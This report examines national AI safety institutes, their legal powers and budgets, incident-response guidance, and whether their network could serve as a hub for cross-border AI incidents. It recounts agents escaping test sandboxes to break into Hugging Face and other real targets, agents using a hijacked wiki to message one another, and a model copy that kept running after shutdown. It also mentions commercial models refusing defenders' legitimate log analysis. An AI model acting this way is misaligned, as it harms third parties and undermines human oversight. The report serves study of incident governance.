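# National AI safety institutes and cross-border AI incidents: powers, limits and the case for a shared hub

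## AI safety institutes and the steps of responding to an incident

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The first two date from November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned a temporary taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The same week, the United States announced its own institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and others followed within about a year, and most of these institutes now belong to a common network.

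Before AI safety institutes existed, governments mostly had to rely on what a developer, the company that trained a model, said it could do. The institutes hired researchers who could check. Much of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and it often depends on pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its release. According to a short briefing by the Royal Australian Air Force, the US institute evaluates models from major technology firms for cybersecurity and national security risks before their public release.

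The institutes' names have changed since 2023. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change is in terminology. An executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An "SI agent" in a US government document of late 2026 is therefore an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, for example by browsing the web or running code, with little human supervision.

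Governments set up AI safety institutes for testing and research. In 2026, agents built by American developers broke into other organisations' systems, some of them abroad, and governments had to decide who should be told about such incidents, who should investigate them and who should share the lessons. One proposal is to make the institutes the hub for this work.

### Institutes, regulators, cyber agencies and databases

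The European Union's AI Office is a regulator and can give developers orders. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the Office may request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve. Most institutes have no such powers and get access to models only by agreement with developers. They produce findings that others may or may not act on.

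A cyber agency is a national body that handles computer security incidents, whoever or whatever caused them. Examples include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the Australian Signals Directorate. These agencies often work together. In May 2026 CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on adopting AI agents with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Cyber agencies know how to trace an intruder through machines and stolen passwords. Working out why a model attempted an intrusion that nobody asked for takes a different skill, closer to the institutes' daily work.

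Public incident databases help researchers count and compare events, but they contain only information that is already public. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that draws on news reports. Its entry on the July 2026 attack described below, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (OECD, 2026), includes a machine-written summary that names the victim but no developer, and a notice that the contents do not represent the OECD's official views.

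### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or takes a significant action that nobody authorised. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The EU's AI Act adds a legal category, the serious incident, which developers must report to the authorities.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, defines a more exact category, the control incident. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.

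That qualifier narrows the category a good deal. An agent that obeys a command an outsider has hidden in a web page, a trick called prompt injection, is following instructions of a sort. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a National Law Review article, explains that the definition excludes such cases, as well as actions that stem from a deliberate backdoor in the model. It adds that a computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outside parties and movement of physical machinery. The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

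When an AI agent strays from its task and breaks into a third party's server, the same event is a control incident for the agent's developer and a cybersecurity incident for the server's owner. The owner usually can't know about the control incident, because the record of whether anyone instructed the agent is in the developer's files. A victim that reports "an attack by an AI agent" may therefore be describing a criminal's tool or a laboratory test gone wrong.

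In a cross-border incident, the developer, the affected party and the evidence are not all in the same country. For example, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Because OpenAI is American and the wiki was German, neither country's authorities could collect all the evidence at home.

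### Six steps, and who knows what

Computer security teams have long followed a standard cycle. A speaker's abstract for a May 2026 workshop, published by NIST (2026), lists the traditional phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The October guidance follows a similar order (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report) and fits ten practices into it. Both schemes mainly describe a single organisation managing its own incidents. Dividing the response into six steps also shows where information has to pass between organisations, which is necessary when an incident begins at a developer and ends on someone else's servers.

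| Step | Information needed | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Alerts, network logs, records of what the agent did | The developer for its own systems, the victim for its own |
| Notification | Whose agent acted, whose systems it reached, which laws apply | The developer knows the agent, the victim knows the damage |
| Containment | Every machine, account and password within the agent's reach | Split between the two, often with cloud companies as well |
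| Technical analysis | The model, the agent's step-by-step record, the victim's logs | Mostly the developer; the victim for its own logs |
| Repair | The flaws that let the agent through, the weakness in training or monitoring | The developer, the victim and the makers of any flawed software |
| Sharing of lessons | Findings with secrets and unrepaired flaws taken out | Whoever carried out the analysis |

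The order is loose. A victim will normally start containment before telling anyone, and analysis continues for weeks after the danger has passed.

Several of the steps are harder with AI agents than with ordinary software. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises what more than 400 participants told NIST at the May workshop. Conventional monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not detect a change in a model's behaviour or an unauthorised action by an agent. Cutting off one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several tools and connected services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently to the same conditions. Japan AISI's framework for AI incident response adds that an organisation may suspend far more than it needs to if it cannot see why the system acted or how far the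 damage extends.

The October guidance addresses these difficulties mostly through record-keeping and caution by developers. It advises them to define each agent's intended limits, restrict network access to an approved list of destinations, and plant canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. They should also have shutdown policies for unintended activity and for monitors that fail or are tampered with. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds the later steps. Developers should preserve the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the environment it ran in, as far as an investigation requires, and confirm that monitoring, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent.

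For notification, the agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, to meet any legal duty to report to CISA, and to voluntarily share information on control incidents and near misses with CAISSI, the American institute, and with an NSA centre for AI security. The last practice is to publish, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The guidance carries out part of a July 2025 White House plan. The plan called on NIST and its institute to work with industry so that standards and response frameworks would cover AI, according to *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon's (2026) slides for the May workshop. NIST also plans to revise its main incident-response manual, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The revision may have two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and one on harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended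 actions.

The October document offers little to victims. It is written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and to a lesser extent for those that deploy them. The chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, made this complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* By his count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and about half of the cases reached an outside party. When an agent runs on a vendor's systems, he writes, the vendor has the record of the agent's actions, while the organisation it acted on has the access logs. He advises keeping those logs where no agent can alter them and treating an agent's account of itself as an unverified claim. He has a commercial interest because his company sells security services, but the split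 he describes is what delayed the tracing of the Hugging Face attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be taking a hacking test in a closed environment compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The dates come from OpenAI's August technical report. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and, for most of the activity, a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

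Hugging Face detected the break-in through an AI-assisted monitoring system, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), dated 16 July. Its staff then expelled the intruder, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. They also did the first technical analysis, using AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours rather than the days they would normally have expected. The commercial models they tried first refused because the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender submitting attack code from an attacker. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own hardware. On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know whose agents had carried out the attack, which model was behind it, or whether a hijacked commercial service or a freely available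 model had powered it.

OpenAI held the missing half of the evidence and had passed over earlier signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the same kind of test. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software store. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. The 5 July discovery came six days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, and it would almost certainly count as a control incident under the October definition. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) focuses on these signs.

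On 17 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, shortly after noon UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its internal systems. Responders began to stop the test runs about five and a half hours later, but did not yet see a connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It added that its investigation had found an OpenAI hostname and the same storage account, which meant that the two companies had been investigating the same event.

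By its own account, OpenAI linked its agent to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. It needed both companies' records to do so. A Reuters report, which Fox Business relayed in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, cites two people and appears to date the realisation to 16 July, when OpenAI read Hugging Face's post. OpenAI replied that the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

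It is much less clear which authorities were told, and when. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the attack to law enforcement; Reuters identified the agency as the FBI. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Two days after OpenAI's public statement of 21 July, The National (2026) still could not establish whether the White House or the federal cyber agencies had been told. The FBI declined to comment. California's law on frontier models did not oblige OpenAI to report.

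The firmest statement comes from European Commission officials, who told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic had just disclosed break-ins by its own models. If OpenAI gave such notice of the Hugging Face attack, the Commission learned of OpenAI's role within about a day of the company discovering it. The technical report's account of the response mentions lawyers, security consultants and affected companies, but no public authority. None of these accounts lists an AI safety institute among those informed, though the spokesperson's "other government authorities" could include one.

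Private organisations examined the attack. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its main findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI research organisations, to assess the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that their 91-page analysis covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine.

To get the flaws the agents had exploited repaired, OpenAI sent the details to a third company, JFrog, which makes the affected software, and worked with it to test the patches. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but then found one more copy still running on 29 July.

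The lessons came out in stages, through OpenAI's first statement (2026) and its updates, a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and the two long reports on 26 August. The companies largely decided how much to disclose and when. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already argued in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that the episode showed a need for better information-sharing requirements.

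### The three jobs of a hub

In the debate that followed, a "hub" means a body that receives incident reports from several countries, analyses them and sends the findings back out. In July, different parties did these jobs. Law enforcement and the Commission received reports, two companies and outside experts they chose did the analysis, and OpenAI and Hugging Face published the findings on their own websites.

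Incident reporting and information sharing are different tasks, and a body can be well placed for one but badly placed for the other. The workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) make this distinction. They treat incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for collective learning.

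Receiving incident reports requires a contact address that developers and victims know, staff on duty at weekends, secure storage, and either a legal duty for companies to report or enough trust that they do so voluntarily. The body receiving the reports does not have to be able to test models. California's law, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them.

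Analyzing an incident requires people who understand how frontier models behave, access to the model or a preserved copy, and records from both the developer and the victim. A body that gets only the developer's report may learn very little about the damage, even if it learns a great deal about the agent.

Distributing an account of an incident depends on permission to share its contents, because a useful account may contain a victim's passwords, a developer's trade secrets, an unpatched software flaw or evidence in a criminal case. The distributor has to know what to remove, and it needs recipients abroad whom its own government trusts. It also has to send some information quickly. A warning about a stolen credential loses most of its value within days, while a finding about how agents behave in tests can wait for a careful report.

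Putting all three jobs in one body would avoid handovers of the kind that delayed OpenAI and Hugging Face by several days. It could also make developers less candid, since they may be more reluctant to report an embarrassing near miss to a body that can fine them than to a technical body that can only advise.

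## What each country's institute may do, and with what resources

The institutes differ widely in their legal powers and budgets. Most can only test and advise, while the EU AI Office can also compel developers. South Korea has written its institute into law but left the power to compel them with a minister. The French and Indian institutes mainly coordinate existing bodies.

### Institutes that test and advise

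The British, American and Japanese institutes came first and share a design. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a think-tank policy brief, says they have a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and places safety evaluations at the centre of their work. These evaluations test, for example, how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The brief lists three core functions (research, standards and cooperation), and incident response is not among them. It also reports a worry that the institutes' close relationship with industry might affect their impartiality. The institutes depend on that relationship for access to unreleased models, so they can hardly avoid it.

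Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says its work includes testing leading systems before release, informing British and allied governments about emerging risks, and funding outside research with more than £15 million in grants. It has over 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and what it calls priority access to top models. In an August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute also says it has "direct lines to No. 10", the Prime Minister's office, and is the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world.

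The available budget figures support the claim about funding, although it is worded in a recruiter's language. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, put the British institute's initial investment at over £100 million, with a commitment to maintain its 2024/25 annual funding until 2030. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the American centre's allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain.

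British access to models began with promises developers made in 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, obtained commitments to pre-release access from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the institute's position, since no law obliges developers to cooperate and good testing gives them a reason to continue.

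The American centre, CAISSI, has a broader list of tasks and far less money. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial models. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and checks foreign models for backdoors. In 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), these cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. Assessment after release comes closest to incident work, but an agreement to assess a model is a much smaller commitment than a promise to hand over the records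 of a break-in.

The NSA, a separate agency, does the classified testing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security under which the NSA administers classified benchmarks and the government runs a review window before a model's release, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Participation is voluntary. The order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a post by the law firm Alston & Bird. A developer with a problem to report therefore faces at least three federal bodies: CAISSI and the NSA for voluntary reports, and CISA for compulsory ones.

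Congress sets CAISI's funding each year. The wording for fiscal year 2026, in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, provides at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the centre. U.S. House members (2026) asked for full funding of this work in a letter about the next budget. The think tank IFP puts the centre's fiscal year 2026 funding at about $15 million, including a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that even a limited centre, running basic evaluations and writing baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, has suggested close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

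CAISSI also has no permanent director. A new director lost the job within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The Associated Press reported in November that the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In June, Senator Ted Budd had written to the White House about reports that someone had directed the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). NIST nevertheless lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face's staff used in July. Z.ai released that model only on 16 June, so the halt either came later than the first reports suggested or did not cover every kind of assessment.

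Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore have smaller advisory institutes. Australia gave its institute A$30 million in the National AI Plan of December 2025 to monitor harms and advise on regulation. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the institute has no statutory powers and that the plan left enforcement to existing regulators. Canada allotted its institute C$50 million over five years from 2024. Singapore built its institute out of the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre that began with a S$50 million grant in 2022. Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The figures for Canada and Singapore come from a comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, which found Japan's funding unclear in 2024.

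### What the renamings changed

When the UK renamed its institute in February 2025, it also narrowed the institute's remit. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kore and Dhawan cite a comparison of the institute's web pages before and after the change, which found that "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience" and that mentions of unequal outcomes had disappeared. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that the narrower remit left a whole range of harms unaddressed.

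The narrower remit caused few problems in the incidents of 2026, because an agent that breaks into a server is a security problem by any definition, and cyberattacks were on Kyle's list. An agent that rejected loan applicants because of their ethnicity would be harder to fit within the remit, although it might harm far more people. A hub built around the British institute would probably handle intrusions well but discrimination poorly.

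The United States changed the purpose of its institute in June 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, a report by the engineering society ASME, includes Lutnick's complaint that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept voluntary testing, and its mandate now also includes the diplomatic task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

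CAISI's instructions to protect American developers from foreign rules matter when a European or Asian authority asks it about an American developer's agent. The centre could still give honest technical help, and a request from another testing institute may raise no difficulty. A regulator considering a fine would have more reason to hesitate before asking. The same outlook shapes the centre's work in the international network of institutes. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation.

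Neither government changed its institute's legal powers, because neither institute had any. The American centre's third name, adopted in autumn 2026, only reflects the government's new terminology.

### The American centre and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Force is a committee of senior officials who coordinate federal policy. It will also consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

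The Force has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which makes it due at the beginning of February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. Under the charter, the Force will review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The charter also proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to notify the government, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports from other media. Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, has already said in an interview that developers must tell the government when problems arise, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.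 He added that officials would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work.

The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff. CAISSI formally remains part of NIST, but its ties to the White House may be closer than that suggests. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, which the article does not name. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could be right, but the critics' concern matters more to foreign partners, because a technical finding is useful to them only if they believe nobody softened it.

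The administration has also encouraged private oversight, which could leave the centre with less to do. Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, agreeing to set up internal controls, hire external auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the work, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). By December they had committed to having the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and holding the committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies hire their own evaluators.

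NIST's own plans for incidents are mainly guidance and discussion. MeriTalk reported in November that NIST intends to set up a "community of interest" to exchange lessons and hold exercises, and to study how monitoring and logging should change so that investigators have usable evidence. This work could make future investigations easier, but it does not give CAISI an emergency team or any right to access information.

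### The EU AI Office can compel answers

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, twenty days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. Enforcement starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Mondaq, a publisher of law firms' commentary, explains that the request is legally binding and must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The Office can ask for documents and anything else it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 covers technical documentation and copyright. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

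If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 before it orders corrections or restrictions. A developer that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August.

An agent is more than a model, and the Act treats the two separately. When one company makes both a model and the product built on it, the AI Office supervises the product too. According to Mondaq, the Office can make two kinds of request about these products. A company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if its reply is misleading. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, the company also risks a fine for an incomplete reply. During an inspection, the Office can interview people and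 visit the company's premises. None of the advisory institutes has similar powers.

Legal powers are of limited use without staff who can interpret the answers they obtain, and the Office was slow to recruit. The Centre for Future Generations found that more than 104 days after its launch in 2024, the Office had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist. The British institute had recruited prominent researchers and published a progress report within 81 days. The Centre concluded that the Office might do better to concentrate on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific body. That criticism is two years old, and the Office's setup budget of €46.5 million was not small. Kore and Dhawan see an advantage in having the people who test models work in the organisation that enforces the law.

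### Statutory, coordinating and outside bodies

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gave it a legal basis. Article 12 allows the Minister of Science and ICT to run an AI safety institute that studies risks, develops evaluation methods and standards, and cooperates with foreign counterparts. Under Article 40 the minister, rather than the institute, can demand documents, send officials to inspect a company suspected of breaking the Act, and order it to stop or correct the violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A large developer would hardly notice a fine of that size, but a public order from a government might matter to it much more.

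The statute still gives the Korean institute some protection, because South Korea's legislature would have to amend the Act to change the tasks listed in Article 12, whereas Lutnick could redirect the American institute with an announcement. That permanence is useful to foreign partners who want to know whom to call in three years.

France created INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025 without setting up a new legal entity. The Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly steer it. Its members are ANSSI (the national cyber agency), Inria (the computer science institute), LNE (the national testing laboratory) and a government office that analyses digital platforms. France's cyber responders and model testers therefore already work within one structure, which most other countries would have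 to arrange during an incident. But INESIA can act only through its members, each of which has its own chain of command.

India announced its institute the same month, under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The institute is a central body that works with partner universities and research bodies, and it has no power to give developers orders. India is not among the ten members of the Network that NIST listed in February 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

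Kenya's membership gives an African government a say in the Network but does not provide a laboratory. Kore and Dhawan report a concern that institutes from poorer countries could become token members if they lack money and technical staff. In an incident, Kenya would probably depend on what richer members chose to tell it.

China has a counterpart outside the Network. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) named a Chinese AI Safety Network among the bodies that may play a similar role. In February 2025 several Chinese universities, laboratories and state research bodies presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's equivalent of an institute. The association represents existing Chinese organisations abroad and has no regulatory authority. Chinese ministries and the internet regulator hold the legal powers,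 so a foreign institute that contacted the association about a Chinese developer's agent would still need a ministry or the regulator to act.

### The institutes compared

The table covers each institute's own powers, and a ministry or regulator in the same country may have more. A dash marks an unconfirmed point.

| Institute | Parent body | Legal basis | Power to demand information | Incident reports | Written role in a live incident | Latest staff and budget |
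|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No statute | None | No duty to send them | None in its listed work | Over 100 technical staff (undated); roughly $80m a year (implied, November 2026) |
| US: CAISSI | NIST, Commerce Department | No statute of its own | None | Voluntary since October 2026 | Receives reports | $10m a year (November 2026), about $15m in fiscal 2026 with a loan |
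| EU: AI Office | European Commission | AI Act | Yes, with fines | Serious incidents, by law | Can question, evaluate and order measures | €46.5m setup budget (2024) |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Science and ICT, through a state research body | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | None; the minister has it | — | — | — |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | No statute | None | No duty to send them | Monitors harms and advises | A$30m (December 2025) |
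| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | No statute | None | No duty to send them | — | C$50m for 2024–29 (2024) |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No statute of its own | None | No duty to send them | Publishes guidance for responders | Budget unclear (2024) |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | No statute of its own | None | No duty to send them | — | S$50m setup grant (2022) |
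| France: INESIA | Defence and security secretariat; enterprise directorate | No separate legal entity | None | — | Acts through its members | — |
| India: AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | No statute | None | — | — | — |
| Kenya: Network member | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | Group of existing bodies | No statute | None | — | — | — |

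The funding columns mix annual budgets, multi-year sums and one-off grants, and several figures are at least two years old, so they support a rough ranking at best. Britain spends far more than any other country whose annual figure is known. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, spends very little.

### One breach, three institutes

Suppose an American developer's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a company's server, as happened at Hugging Face. Suppose also that, unlike Hugging Face, the company finds a clue to the developer's identity on the first day. What an institute could lawfully do would depend on whether the server was in Manchester, Seoul or Munich.

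In the Manchester case, the AI Security Institute could ask the developer for the agent's records, study the company's logs if the company agreed, brief the Prime Minister's office and warn allied governments. If its staff had tested the model before, they could tell the responders what it could do, perhaps within hours, which might be the most valuable help anyone offered that day. But the institute could not order the developer to preserve evidence or even to respond. The police could open a criminal investigation into the intrusion, but they would normally have to go through the American authorities to compel an American company to hand over its records.

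The institute's researchers in Seoul could offer the same kind of analysis, with less money than their British colleagues. The ministry could go further and demand documents from the developer if it suspected a violation of the AI Basic Act. The Act requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative in South Korea who can receive such a demand. To show that a break-in violated the Act, officials would have to connect it to one of the Act's safety duties, which apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

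In the Munich case, the AI Office could start with the same telephone call, and the developer would know that it might be fined for staying silent. A binding request needs a written legal basis and a deadline, so it probably wouldn't produce an answer on the first day, but it could produce a full one within weeks, which matters more to an investigation. The Office could inspect the developer's offices in Europe, but not its headquarters in California. It would have no authority over the victim's server, so the German police and cyber agency would have to collect the evidence there.

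The AI Office's power is also least certain where the model has never been on the market. One example is the prototype that carried out most of the July attack, which OpenAI never intended to release. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. For the most capable models, however, the Commission's guidelines say that a developer's duties apply throughout the model's life, starting with the main training run. The Office could cite those guidelines against a developer that claimed the exemption.

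## The case for making the institutes' network the hub

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union to improve how they test AI models. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Several researchers and policy groups want the Network, or the institutes in it, to handle cross-border incidents as well. Their proposals differ, but in a rough combination of them, a developer or victim would report an incident to the institute in their own country, which would alert its counterparts. The institute with the best access to the model would lead the analysis, and the Network would circulate the findings.

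### Why institutes might do this well

Hugging Face's staff worked out within hours what the intruder had done to their systems, but they had no way to find out why an AI agent had done it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports what METR, one of the organisations that later examined the attack, thinks investigators should establish. This includes which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed, whether it deceived anyone, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should then try to trace the behaviour to the way the developer trained the model, which means running the model again and studying its training data.

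Unlike most cyber investigators, institute staff run models under controlled conditions every week. But METR asks for independent researchers, who would not have to work for a government. Its argument supports using people with the institutes' skills, wherever they work.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed those skills on an incident of its own. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents under test had acted against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published a technical report a week later. They found unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs of the same challenge. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) adds that the runs involved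 seven models and that the institute catalogued about 19 such actions. Almost all came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its safety classifiers switched off.

A hub would want to circulate this kind of breakdown, by model and by run. But AISI owned the machines, the logs and the test, so it did not have to ask anyone for evidence. An institute investigating a break-in by a developer's agent would start with none of them.

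The second advantage is that developers already deal with the institutes. Anthropic thanked AISI for its leadership on the July incident, and OpenAI wrote that such incidents showed the importance of working with outside evaluators, as Mint reported. Polite statements are weak evidence of a close working relationship, but it helps if a developer's engineers know whom to call on the first day of an incident. A new body would have to build those relationships from scratch.

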